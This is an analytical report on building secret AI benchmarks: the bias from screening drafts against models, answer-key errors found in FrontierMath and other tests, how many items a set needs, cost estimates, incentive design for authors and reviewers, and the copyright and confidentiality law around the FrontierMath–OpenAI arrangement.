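Many evaluators want items that the best models cannot yet answer. The obvious method is to test each draft on those models and discard any that the models solve. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in 2025, used this method on a large scale. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions that the models failed went to human reviewers.

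Screening exposes every draft, including rejected ones, to each developer whose model is used. It also biases the comparison between models. Suppose models A and B each solve 50 of 100 drafts, and 35 of those drafts are solved by both. If the evaluator screens with A and discards the 50 drafts A solved, A has solved none of the remaining 50 and B has solved 15. B then appears far better than A on the finished set, although they did equally well on the original drafts.

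The size of the bias depends on how much the models overlap in the problems they solve, and Epoch AI's pooled runs suggest that they overlap a lot. Epoch AI divided the runs into six groups, mostly by system, and found that 140 of the 165 problems solved in any run were solved by at least two groups. Screening with one strong model therefore makes a set harder for most other models too, though it is still hardest for the model used.

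One failure is also weak evidence that a model cannot solve a problem, because its responses vary from run to run. In the same data, a single run of GPT-5 solved 85 of the 290 problems, and 32 runs together solved 134. If Epoch AI had kept only the problems that GPT-5 failed in one run, about a quarter of them would have been problems the model could solve in 32 runs. When an evaluator retests the screening model on the problems that were kept, the model's score rises above zero even though its ability hasn't changed.

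Screening out questions that a model can already solve also raises the error rate among those that remain. A question with a wrong stored answer looks the same as a hard one, because even the best model fails to match the answer. If 10 of 100 drafts have wrong answers and a model solves 60 of the 90 sound ones, discarding those 60 leaves 40 drafts, 10 of them faulty. The error rate has risen from 10% to 25%. Blind solving should therefore come after screening, or the evaluator should repeat it on the items that survive.

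An evaluator can avoid much of this by judging difficulty from how long human experts take. If it must screen drafts with a model, it can run an open model on its own computers, exclude that model from the published comparison, and leave a random portion of the drafts unscreened to measure the bias from screening.

### The FrontierMath audit

Epoch AI's early estimates of FrontierMath's error rate were low. For the launch in November 2024, its reviewers rechecked a random subsample and found that about 1 problem in 20 needed correction. Besiroglu and colleagues compared this rate to that of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and announced that Epoch AI would extend expert review and its bounties for reporting errors. In October 2025, Epoch AI gave its original estimate as 7%. At that point it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems, and it assumed a rate of 10% to be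 cautious.

Individual errors continued to surface. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records three corrections in January 2026. The first was to a faulty marking program for one Tier 4 problem, and re-marking old responses gave credit to five OpenAI models. The second was to an incorrect problem statement. Epoch AI reran that problem on every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, and two of them solved the corrected version. Those two had also gained credit from the re-marking. Each of the tier's 48 private problems is worth about 2 points, so their scores rose by about 4 points without any change in the models. The third correction was to a public sample problem.

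On 11 May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in all four tiers of FrontierMath. It believed most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review before releasing new scores. It released version 2 on 12 June, and *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists the changes.

| | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Share affected | Problems after |
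|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% | 43 |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% | 338 |

Errors were about as common in Tier 4 as in the easier tiers, but Epoch AI removed 14% of the Tier 4 problems and under 2% of the others. Perhaps a faulty research-level problem is harder to repair because few people besides its author know what the answer should be.

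In these notices, Epoch AI describes the audit only in outline, saying that models flagged problems and people then reviewed them. It does not name the models, give the number of reviewers, or break the errors down by type. It had earlier listed the possible faults as fatal ambiguities in the problem statement and mistakes in the stored answer or the marking program. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical", which fits a format where one wrong digit or missing condition makes a problem unanswerable.

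If the 42% figure is right and the 2024 sample was typical, the second reviewers caught roughly one error in eight. The comparison is inexact, because Epoch AI added problems after that sample and may have applied a stricter standard in 2026. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that the reviewers mostly followed the problem writers' reasoning instead of solving the problems themselves. Models could not have caught the missed errors at the launch. None of the six that Epoch AI tested for the announcement solved more than 2% of the problems, and a model that cannot solve a problem can seldom show that its stored answer is wrong. An AI audit of very hard problems may become possible only once models can solve most of them, and by then the set will be of little further use for evaluation.

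The errors also distorted Epoch AI's estimate of how many problems were too hard for the models. By October 2025, models had produced the stored answer at least once for 57% of the private problems in Tiers 1 to 3, and Epoch AI guessed that repeated runs of the same models would level off below 70%. It attributed 10 points of the remaining 30 to errors and the other 20 to problems too hard for those models. If a third of the problems had fatal errors, no model could score much above 67%, so many of the problems in that 20% were probably faulty.

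Faulty items usually lower scores, and a simple model shows by how much. If a share e of the items cannot be answered correctly as marked, and a model solves a share s of the sound ones, its score is

score = (1 − e) × s

If e is one third, a model that solves 90% of the sound items scores 60%, and one that solves 75% scores 50%. The models are still ranked correctly, but the gap between them has shrunk from 15 points to 10, so chance can more easily hide or reverse it.

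The results of version 2 roughly match this pattern. Epoch AI reports that all scores rose and the models' ranking stayed similar. Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest model, came first with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. The consultancy Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) collects some before-and-after Tier 4 scores from other leaderboards and press reports. Google's AI co-mathematician rose from 48% (23 of 48 private problems) to about 76% (31 of 41). Twelve corrected problems could easily account for eight more right answers. GPT-5.5 rose from 35% to 72.5%, a gain of at least twelve problems. The corrections could explain that whole gain only if the model had failed all twelve problems before and solved them all after, so part of the rise probably came from different settings or chance.

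### Errors in other expert-written tests

High error rates are common in expert-written tests, although auditors count errors in such different ways that their percentages do not form a ranking.

Wang and colleagues had an AI agent read 34,285 tasks from 168 tests and flag any fault it judged serious enough to make a task unsolvable. It flagged 25.7% of the tasks. The rate was lowest in mathematics (13.2%) and coding (14.1%), and highest in medicine (41.5%) and safety (42.2%), where marking often depends on a written guide or on another model's judgement. Many of these flags are probably mistaken. When an earlier version of the agent's underlying model checked two scientific tests with lists of known faults, only 41% and 50% of its findings clearly matched a listed fault. The lists may be incomplete, so the true precision could be higher.

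Careful human review does not prevent such faults. Gabor's *Every Benchmark is Broken* notes that tasks in Terminal-Bench 2, a test of work at a computer's command line, had received an average of three hours of human review each. The test's maintainers later proposed repairs to 22 of its 89 tasks. Wang and colleagues' agent had independently found 14 of the 21 substantive faults that those repairs addressed. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) audited two tests that people had already reviewed and concluded that several rounds of expert validation may not be enough. Its audit of 50 complex tasks with five models cost under $15, though experts still had to check the findings.

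Reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam had much less time, and did not have to verify an author's full reasoning if this would take more than five minutes. The research organisation FutureHouse examined the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions, using an AI system to search the literature and experts to check a sample. It estimated that published evidence directly contradicted 29% of the answers (*About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, 2025). The exam's makers then commissioned their own review of questions in biology, chemistry and health, which put expert disagreement at about 18%. Even 18% is far too high for a test on which developers compete over a few points.

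Whether errors change the order of models depends on the kind of error. A wrong number in an answer key penalises every model that solves the problem, while a marking program that rejects some valid solutions penalises only the models that choose those solutions. Stanford researchers warned in a 2025 article that flawed tests can promote weak models and penalise better ones. Wang and colleagues found that rankings shifted when they removed flagged tasks, and that average scores rose by 9.9% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. FrontierMath's rankings may have held because its marking compares a single answer, which leaves little room for differences in style.

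### Whether publication gets errors corrected sooner

Critics of secret tests argue that a public test gets corrected sooner because anyone can read it and report a mistake. Terminal-Bench 2's maintainers, for example, proposed their repairs within months of its release. FutureHouse could examine Humanity's Last Exam only because the questions and answers were public. Mathematicians outside the FrontierMath project could not check its problems, and most developers could not contest a mark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI, which commissioned the 300 core problems, was the only developer with access to most of the answers.

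Public tests can also carry errors for years. The knowledge test MMLU has been public since 2020, and developers reported scores on it for most of that time. In December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder released a study in which they tested twelve models from three companies on 5,406 MMLU questions. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they found that 63 of 69 disputed questions had wrong stored answers. In FrontierMath's public sample, one of the ten problems from Tiers 1 to 3 had an error in its statement that Epoch AI fixed only in January 2026, almost a year after the date of that version.

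Publication makes correction possible, but somebody still has to solve the items again, and most users of a test only want the score. The larger the set and the harder the items, the less likely volunteers are to do this work. Epoch AI's own staff and reviewers found FrontierMath's errors once they looked systematically, and Epoch AI then announced the result, which was embarrassing for its best-known product. The keeper of another secret set might not look, or might correct the items quietly. Outsiders could not tell, which is the stronger argument against secrecy. Independent audits could help, and Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI had launched Benchmark Reviews, a programme that audits AI tests. But an auditor of a secret set must first gain access to it, and each additional reader increases the risk of a leak.

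An evaluator can check the stored answers without showing the set to anyone new, by searching the responses of models it has already tested for items on which several models agree with one another and disagree with the stored answer. In the MMLU study, the models' shared answer was correct in 61 of the disputed cases. On FrontierMath's faulty public problem, several models had been giving the right answer to the question as it was worded. The check works especially well when answers are large numbers, because two models are very unlikely to reach the same one by chance. Models can still share a misconception, so an expert has to solve each suspicious item again. The check also misses items on which every model fails in a different way, so people still need to solve the hardest part of the set blind.

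Using a model to audit the material reveals more to its developer than testing the model does, because a test normally sends only the questions, while an audit also sends the stored answers and often the full solutions. Evaluators can avoid this by hosting an open model themselves, but it may miss subtler errors. It is best to audit before publishing the first score, since every later correction means re-marking answers or rerunning models, and some older models may no longer be available.

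## How large the set must be and what it costs

A commissioned set needs enough items to detect the smallest gap between two scores that would change a user's decision. The number of items largely determines the price.

### The margin of error on one score

The items in a set are a sample of all those the authors could have written, and another sample would have given a slightly different score. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance variation. For a model that answers a share p of n independent items correctly, it is

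SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 300 items and a score of 50%, the standard error is √(0.25 / 300) = 0.029, or 2.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 44.3% to 55.7%. At a score of 90%, the standard error is 1.7 points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items. FrontierMath's hardest tier has had 41 private problems since the 2026 corrections, so a score of 50% on it has a standard error of 7.8 points.

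The formula assumes that the items are independent, but questions about the same material often aren't. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may miss several questions at once. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports that, for the Anthropic models Miller used, the correct standard error on DROP was 3.05 times what the formula gives, so the 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones. A hospital that buys three questions about each of 100 invented patients will usually get less precision than from 300 separate cases, although the extra questions are cheaper to write.

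### Comparing two models

Suppose an evaluator gives one set to model A and a different set of equal difficulty to model B. The number of items needed in each set is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

Here δ is the true gap between the models. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap. V is the variance of the difference on a single item. For two models near 50% accuracy, V is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and detecting a 5-point gap takes about 1,570 items in each set. The same formula applies to a twin set, where one model answers both old and new items. Detecting an 8-point inflation takes about 610 items of each kind.

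V is usually smaller when both models answer the same items. Items that both models solve, or both miss, add nothing to the difference between their scores, so V is roughly the share of items on which they disagree. Two unrelated models that each score 50% would disagree on half the items, so V would still be 0.5. Real models disagree less often because they tend to find the same items hard. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that V is usually close to p(1 − p), the variance of one model's score. At 50% this means V ≈ 0.25, which halves the requirement to about 785 items.

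Closely related systems disagree less often, so a smaller set can detect a given gap between them. *PolyRoute* (2026) calculates that, at a 1% risk of a false alarm, the smallest gap a 322-item test can detect is 3.3 points if two systems disagree on 3% of the items and 9.5 points if they disagree on 25%.

Running each model several times also helps, because part of the variation comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, Wang found that averaging over many answers cut the standard error of the difference between two models from 4 points to 1 or 2. If it halves the standard error, a quarter of the variance comes from the choice of items and stays however often the models run. The other three quarters shrink in proportion to the number of runs. On these assumptions, with both models near 50%, the requirements are:

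| Comparison | Items needed to detect a 5-point gap | Smallest gap detectable with 300 items |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sets, one run | 1,570 in each | 11.4 points (300 in each) |
| Same items, one run | 785 | 8.1 points |
| Same items, four runs | 343 | 5.3 points |

Running a 300-item set more times could never bring the detectable gap below about 4 points, and it cannot widen the range of subjects the set covers.

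Miller suggests that test-makers use the formula to decide how many questions to commission, and recommends at least 1,000. In the supporting example, detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 items. The correct number is 727, because the example's stated assumptions make V equal to 1/12, not 1/9. But the example also assumes that a model's answers never vary from run to run. With one run per model and both scores near 50%, Wang's rule gives about 2,180 items. A commissioner can get a better estimate by writing 50 items first, running two models on them several times, and measuring V.

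Commissioned sets commonly contain faulty items, which reduce the effective size of the set because both models being compared usually fail them. If a third of a 300-item set is faulty, it separates models about as well as 200 sound items. Sets are also commonly divided into a part the developer can access and a part withheld from it, which reduces the effective size too. With 250 items in the seen part and 50 in the unseen part, the difference between a model's scores on the two has a standard error of √(0.25/250 + 0.25/50), or 7.7 points. The evaluator would have an 80% chance of detecting an advantage on the seen part only if it reached about 22 points.

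### The cost formula

Most of the cost grows with the number of drafts, and the rest is more or less fixed:

C = N × [a + k(1/y − 1) + (s + r)/y] + M + L + T×S + m×R + F

- N is the number of finished items, and y is the share of drafts that the evaluator accepts.
- a is the author's fee for an accepted item, and k is the fee for a rejected one.
- s and r are the costs of independent solving and of review, per draft.
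- M is management and L is legal work.
- S is secure storage per year, and T is the number of years of use.
- R is the cost of running the set on one model, and m is the number of models.
- F is the cost of later corrections and replacements.

The acceptance rate affects the cost because someone has to check the rejected items too. Scale AI kept 57% of its arithmetic drafts. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* describes an automated process that turned 338 recorded programming sessions into 242 tasks, a yield of 72%. The figures in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) imply that expert reviewers read about five questions for each one published.

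### What authors and experts charge

The best evidence on FrontierMath's ordinary fees is Epoch AI's *Question Writer, Math Benchmark (Contractor)*, a job advertisement that does not name the benchmark but closely fits it. It offered $300 for the easiest acceptable question and up to $1,000 for the hardest, plus $2,000 a month for full-time writers. Epoch AI expected a full-time writer to receive about $10,000 a month, so about $8,000 would come from writing 8 of the hardest questions or about 27 of the easiest. Including the monthly payment, each question would cost between $375 and $1,250.

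Problems for the hardest tier cost far more. According to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*, mathematicians earned $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini model could not solve. Epoch AI also paid travel stipends for its symposium on the tier and gave an award for the best problem.

Prizes can look much cheaper when contributors are also offered co-authorship. Humanity's Last Exam offered $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. That total of $500,000 averages $200 for each of the 2,500 published questions, little more than the $149 that Scale AI paid per item of school arithmetic. The exam's organisers also offered co-authorship of the paper to anyone with an accepted question. At least 1,950 of the published questions earned no money, so the average reflects how much academics value a publication as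 well as the cost of the work.

Hourly rates help to estimate the cost of solving and reviewing tasks. *A2RBench* (2026) takes $50 an hour as a typical rate for expert annotation. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) uses ordinary American wages to estimate the cost of reviewing GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks from 44 occupations. Assuming 30 tasks per occupation, five reviews per task and 109 minutes per review, the total is $566,296, or $429 per task, which implies an average wage of $47 an hour. The researchers have little confidence in this figure and treat it as a probable minimum, because it excludes the cost of writing the tasks and the 109 minutes come from grading finished work rather than reviewing tasks.

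Scarce specialists cost more than average wages suggest. Rein and colleagues paid the contributors to GPQA, a set of hard science questions, close to $100 an hour on average, including bonuses. Long tasks raise the cost further. FrontierCode tests whether a software project's maintainers would accept a model's changes, and *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) cites a figure of over 40 hours of maintainers' work per task. Even at $50 an hour, each task would cost more than $2,000.

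For comparison, Rudner (2010) estimated that each usable question on the GMAT, a secure entrance test for business schools, cost $1,500 to $2,500 to develop. Prices have since risen by roughly half. Examination boards can spread this cost over many sittings and thousands of fee-paying candidates, whereas an AI evaluator may test only a few dozen models.

### What FrontierMath probably cost

Neither Epoch AI nor OpenAI has published what FrontierMath cost. An estimate posted on an internet forum put it between $400,000 and $2 million. The estimate had low, medium and high versions, which all included $100,000 for a project lead and assumed 1,000 problems at $300, $500 and $1,000 each, respectively. The medium and high versions added three months of monthly payments to 10 and 60 full-time authors, and overheads of 30% and 50%.

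The figure of 1,000 problems appears to come from a different project. Epoch AI's job advertisement *Senior Mathematician, AI Benchmarking* was for someone to lead the creation of about 1,000 problems, some as easy as high-school competition questions, and it listed FrontierMath among "separate but related" projects. FrontierMath had 350 problems before the 2026 corrections, 50 of them in the hardest tier. The table repeats the forum calculation with 350 problems, first at the original prices and then with $7,500 for each of the 50 hardest.

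| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 problems, as posted | $400,000 | $858,000 | $2.19 million |
| 350 problems, same prices | $205,000 | $436,000 | $1.22 million |
| 300 at those prices, 50 at $7,500 | $565,000 | $891,000 | $1.70 million |

The higher fee for the hardest tier nearly cancels the effect of the smaller number, so the original range was roughly right, but for the wrong reason. The high estimate is still doubtful because it assumes 60 full-time authors, and Epoch AI advertised for at most three. Three authors over six months would lower it to about $1.2 million. A range of $600,000 to $1.2 million, or about $1,600 to $3,500 per problem, is more plausible.

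That range may be too low. It leaves out the costs of the symposium, of correcting 135 problems in 2026, and of a pilot that Epoch AI says the investor Nat Friedman funded. It is also based on the assumption that Epoch AI paid $7,500 for every problem in the hardest tier, which the magazine's account does not establish.

### A budget for 300 items

The following budget is for a set of 300 difficult short-answer items, used for two years. GPQA lasted about that long before models saturated it, according to Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed*. The evaluator accepts 60% of drafts, so authors write 500. One expert solves every draft blind, and a second solves the 350 that pass the first check.

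| Cost | Basis | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Author fees | 300 accepted items at $1,000 | $300,000 |
| Rejected drafts | 200 at $250 | $50,000 |
| Independent solving | 850 attempts of 3 hours at $100 an hour | $255,000 |
| Review | 500 drafts, 1 hour each at $100 | $50,000 |
| Management | One lead for 7 months at $200,000 a year | $117,000 |
| Legal work | Contracts and advice | $20,000 |
| Secure storage | 2 years at $10,000 | $20,000 |
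| Model runs | 20 models, 4 runs of 300 items, $2 per answer | $48,000 |
| Corrections | 60 items, 6 hours each at $100 | $36,000 |
| Replacements | 10 items at $2,200 | $22,000 |
| **Total** | | **$918,000** |

The total comes to $3,060 per item, or $1,530 per item per year of use. If the set lasted only one year and the evaluator tested half as many models, the total would fall only slightly, to $884,000, but the annual cost per item would almost double, to about $2,950.

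The author fee is the top of Epoch AI's advertised range, and the lead's salary and seven-month term come from its advertisement for a senior mathematician. The legal and storage costs are guesses, but doubling both would add only 4% to the total. The budget assumes that blind solving cuts the share of items needing later repair or removal to about half of FrontierMath's 42%.

Authors receive only a third of the money, and independent solving costs nearly as much. Cutting back on solving would save money, but each accepted item costs about $2,200 in fees, solving and review, so a set in which a third of the items were faulty would waste around $220,000.

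The cost of model runs depends mostly on how long the models work. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a test of AI research assistants, reports average costs of $0.21 to $2.13 per answer for three commercial systems. Hard mathematics can cost far more. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes running each model four times on every open problem, with up to a million tokens of output per attempt. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, running a 300-item set this way could cost up to $30,000 per model. Testing 20 models could cost up to $600,000, twice the authors' fees.

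At $2 per answer, however, extra runs are much cheaper than extra items. Going from one run to four costs $36,000 across the 20 models and reduces the smallest detectable gap from 8.1 to 5.3 points. Matching that precision with one run would take nearly 390 more items, at a cost of about $840,000.

An evaluator may recover part of the cost by selling access. Epoch AI sells the programs that check solutions to its open problems and puts the proceeds towards paying mathematicians, its main expense. As of July 2026, OpenAI was the only buyer. Selling access to a secret set is harder, since the buyer may be a developer whose models the set is supposed to test.

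### Fees, prizes and hourly pay

A fixed fee for each accepted item makes the budget predictable and encourages authors to finish. It also rewards them for getting items past the reviewers with as little work as possible, for instance by writing five versions of one idea. If the fee rises with difficulty, as Epoch AI's did, authors have a reason to make an item look harder than it is. The budget's $250 for rejected drafts is meant to make authors more willing to give up a flawed item.

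Prizes attract people who would never answer a job advertisement, and they reward exceptional ideas. They also shift the risk to authors, most of whom go unpaid, and leave reviewers to sort the submissions. Humanity's Last Exam drew so many attempts that its prize pool came to about $7 per attempt. People with little chance of a prize do best by submitting many quick questions, which can overwhelm reviewers. If the set must stay secret, a contest also leaves many losing drafts with people who no longer have much reason to protect them.

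Paying for questions that a model is marked wrong on also rewards questions with mistaken answer keys. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* (2022) reports paying crowd workers $2 per question and another $1 if it fooled a model. The $7,500 reward for FrontierMath's hardest tier was a much larger incentive of the same kind. The 2026 audit found faults slightly less often in that tier than in the others, so there is no sign that the reward raised the error rate, though differences in the authors and judges could have hidden such an effect.

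A bonus is safer if it depends on checkers' judgments as well as on difficulty. *QuALITY* (2021), a reading test with long passages, paid writers $12.50 per passage and another $1.20 for each question that met three conditions: most checkers agreed with the writer's answer, most found the question clear, and most people who answered under time pressure got it wrong. About 42% of the questions earned the bonus. Rein and colleagues similarly rewarded GPQA writers when experts answered correctly and skilled outsiders did not. Writers cannot easily earn such a bonus with an ambiguous question, because the experts would disagree about the answer.

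Hourly pay suits blind solvers and reviewers because they should take as long as an item needs, whereas a reviewer paid per item earns more by approving items quickly. But hourly pay rewards slowness and does not ensure effort. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition*, which measured how well people could do on the problems, guaranteed participants $150 for four and a half hours, about $33 an hour, and encouraged effort with a further $10,000 in prizes.

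Evaluators can also check the reviewers' work. In the 2022 reading study, about one validation task in ten had a known answer. Workers who got at least 80% of these right received a bonus, and the researchers dropped those who scored below 60%. The keeper of a commissioned set could similarly plant a few items with deliberate errors and pay reviewers extra for finding them.

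## Contracts, copyright and consent

Copyright, the legal right to control the copying and publication of a text, usually belongs first to whoever wrote it, even if someone else paid for the work. A commissioner therefore needs a signed agreement to obtain it. The agreement normally also binds the author to secrecy, and signing it is the author's last good chance to find out who will use the item and for what. OpenAI's contract with Epoch AI made OpenAI the owner of the FrontierMath problems, but many of the mathematicians who wrote them did not know that OpenAI was involved.

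### Who owns an item

US law makes an exception for a "work made for hire", and treats the party that ordered such a work as its author. Anything employees write as part of their job falls under the exception. Most item writers are freelancers, and for them the U.S. Copyright Office's *Works Made for Hire* sets four conditions:

- The work belongs to one of nine categories, which include a test and answer material for a test.
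- The commissioner and the author have a written agreement.
- The agreement expressly calls the item a work made for hire.
- Every party signs it.

Test items fit the nine categories of commissioned work that can be made for hire more easily than most writing does; a commissioned novel, for example, fits none of them. A work's status depends on the facts when it is created, so the commissioner should collect signatures before anyone starts writing. The Copyright Office's guidance does not define "test", and a court could conceivably decide that Congress meant only examinations for people. A cautious commissioner therefore adds a clause in which the author transfers the copyright if the item turns out not to be a work made for hire.

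A copyright transfer must be in writing and signed by the owner, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 2*, which reproduces the Copyright Act's ownership provisions. An author who transfers copyright can take it back decades later, even if the contract forbids this. If the work is never published, the author can do so during a five-year period that begins 40 years after signing. This right doesn't apply to works made for hire, but the difference hardly matters for an AI test that will be out of date within a few years.

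Without a signed agreement, the commissioner has a copy of the material but not the copyright. Where the items form a collective work, such as an anthology, US law presumes that the compiler may reproduce and distribute each one only as part of that collection, a revision of it or a later collection in the same series. Those rights might be enough to run a test, but not to license individual items to a developer.

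UK law has no special category for tests. Under the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*, the author is the first owner unless they wrote the work as an employee in the course of their job. Transferring ownership requires a written assignment signed by the author. If the contract doesn't mention copyright, a court may infer a licence for the purpose of the commission, but the government's guidance *Ownership of copyright works* warns that this licence may be limited and non-exclusive. A hospital with such a licence could probably run the test it commissioned, but would have difficulty selling access to it or suing someone who copied it.

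British authors also have moral rights, which protect their personal connection to a work. MyLawyer's *Moral rights* lists four rights: to be named, to object to derogatory treatment, to privacy in certain photographs and films, and not to have a work falsely attributed to them. None gives an author control over first publication, and Mondaq's *Comparative Guide* confirms that no older common-law right of first publication remains. An author who assigns the copyright therefore has no say over publication unless the contract gives them one.

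German law leaves more rights with the author. *Rights of authors*, touring artists' guide for artists working in Germany, explains that authors cannot fully transfer their exploitation rights and instead grant rights of use, which may be exclusive. The law firm RPC lists a right of publication among Germany's moral rights. A contract with a German author should therefore record the author's agreement to keep the item unpublished while the test is in use, and state what happens afterwards.

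A set with authors in several countries needs a clause that works in all of them. A hospital that commissions questions from doctors could write:

> You and the hospital agree that every item you write for this test is a work made for hire. If the law does not allow that, you transfer the copyright to the hospital by signing below. If the law does not allow a transfer either, you give the hospital the exclusive right to use the item for testing AI models.

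If an expert writes a question as part of their job at a university or hospital, the employer might own it, in which case the expert could not sell it. The contract should ask authors to confirm that their employer has no claim to the item or has agreed to the arrangement.

### What the law can do about a leak

Because owning an item does not keep it secret, evaluators mainly rely on confidentiality agreements, trade-secret law and copyright. These apply to different people and fail in different ways.

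A confidentiality agreement binds only the people who sign it. If an author posts an item online, the evaluator can claim damages from the author or ask a court to forbid further disclosure, but it has no claim under the agreement against a stranger who reads the post. The damages may also be small. Replacing an item costs about $2,200 on the earlier budget for 300 items, and a lawsuit would quickly cost more than that. The greater loss is doubt about the set's scores, which is hard to price. The agreement is more useful for prevention. It can set rules for handling drafts and require authors to report accidents immediately. Heavy penalties could discourage such reports, and an evaluator can replace a leaked item only if it knows about the leak.

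Trade-secret law also applies to people who never signed anything. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information that has economic value because others do not know it, if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. The European Union and the United Kingdom apply a similar test. An unpublished item fits this test well, since most of its value depends on models not having seen it. The owner can take legal action against someone who steals the item, or who uses it knowing that it was obtained by breaking a promise to keep it secret.

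Trade secret protection requires reasonable measures to keep the set secret, so everyday precautions matter legally. An evaluator that limits access, keeps a list of readers and has each of them sign an agreement can show that it treated the set as a secret. If it instead emails the whole set to sixty authors so they can compare ideas, it may have no trade secret to defend. The law also does not stop someone else from independently devising the same problem. Once an item is common knowledge, its owner may still recover damages from whoever took it, but can no longer protect it as a secret.

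The owner of a leaked item still holds the copyright, and can demand that a website remove the item and sue people who copy it. However, section 102(b) of the U.S. Code (2001) excludes ideas, procedures and discoveries from copyright, so copyright may not stop somebody from posing the same problem in new words. Reworded copies were enough to raise scores in experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues. US courts disagreed in 2025 about whether a developer infringes copyright by training on a text.

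The owner of an American work generally has to register it before suing for infringement, and can claim statutory damages (fixed sums) only for infringement that began after registration. Ordinary registration would defeat the purpose of a secret test, because the applicant must deposit a copy. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Secure Tests* (2017) explains that the law opens deposits to public inspection and requires the Office to keep those of unpublished works for the full term of copyright, which is 120 years for works made for hire.

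The U.S. Copyright Office has had a special procedure for registering secure tests since 1978. Under its current rule, *Secure tests*, the applicant uploads a questionnaire and a redacted copy with enough visible text to identify the work. If the test seems to qualify, staff examine the full version in person or remotely, then keep only the redacted copy and a signed declaration. According to the Office's *Secure Tests* (2021), registration takes effect from the day the Office received the application, fee and redacted copy, and the certificate carries a note about the special procedure.

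One application can cover any number of items, but they must all have the same author and the same claimant. This gives a commissioner a reason to prefer works made for hire. A hospital that is the legal author of 300 items could register them together, but if it had acquired them by transfer from sixty doctors, it would need about sixty applications. Each item must also qualify for copyright on its own, and a one-line problem with a numerical answer might not.

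The larger difficulty is that the Office designed the procedure for examinations of people, and on a literal reading of its rules most commissioned sets would not qualify. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration of Secure Tests* cites the SAT, the American university entrance test, as an example. A secure test must take place under supervision, on scheduled dates, at centres where the test takers physically assemble, and its owner must account for every copy afterwards. The Office began to accept online tests during the COVID-19 pandemic, and its *Secure Tests Rulemaking* records that it extended the change indefinitely in 2023. But the change covers only tests that normally took place at centres before 8 May 2020. A new AI test has no such history, and an evaluator that sends items over an API cannot account for the copy that reaches the developer.

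| Protection | Whom it reaches | What the owner can obtain after a leak | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement | People who signed | Damages, or an order against further disclosure | No claim against strangers |
| Trade-secret law | People who took or used the item improperly | Damages, or an order to stop using it | Ends once the item is common knowledge |
| Copyright | People who copy the wording | Removal of copies, damages | Does not cover the idea |
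| Secure-test registration | The same people as copyright | Easier access to US courts and statutory damages, without a public copy | AI tests may not qualify |

None of these remedies makes a leaked item unknown again. A website may take a page down after a crawler has copied it. A court might order a developer to delete a file, but a model that has learned the answer keeps it unless the developer retrains or withdraws the model. The evaluator would also have to prove that the developer trained on the item, and most of the evidence would be on the developer's computers. Legal action can deter leaks and sometimes compensate for them, but the evaluator still has to replace the item.

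### The FrontierMath dispute

OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 core FrontierMath problems, so copyright could not stop it from using them however it liked. Its agreement with Epoch AI let Epoch AI test any company's models and publish the results, but not share the questions and answers with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. Unlike its competitors, OpenAI could therefore run the test on its own models whenever it wanted.

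The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported on an online post by a contractor on the project. According to the post, the contributors had signed confidentiality agreements about the problems, and most believed that their work would stay private and that only Epoch AI would use it. Epoch AI had told some of the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but had not named it.

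On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, far above any earlier model. A footnote in a new version of the FrontierMath paper, released the same day, acknowledged OpenAI's support but did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems and could read most of the solutions. The contractor complained in January. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions.

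Epoch AI gave two accounts of why it had not disclosed OpenAI's involvement. In his apology, Besiroglu said the contract had prevented Epoch AI from revealing who was paying, or that OpenAI had access to the data, until around the o3 launch. Within days, Epoch AI wrote in a clarification that the agreement had not prevented it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. It had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement publicly, which it requested before announcing the benchmark in November and received before the o3 launch.

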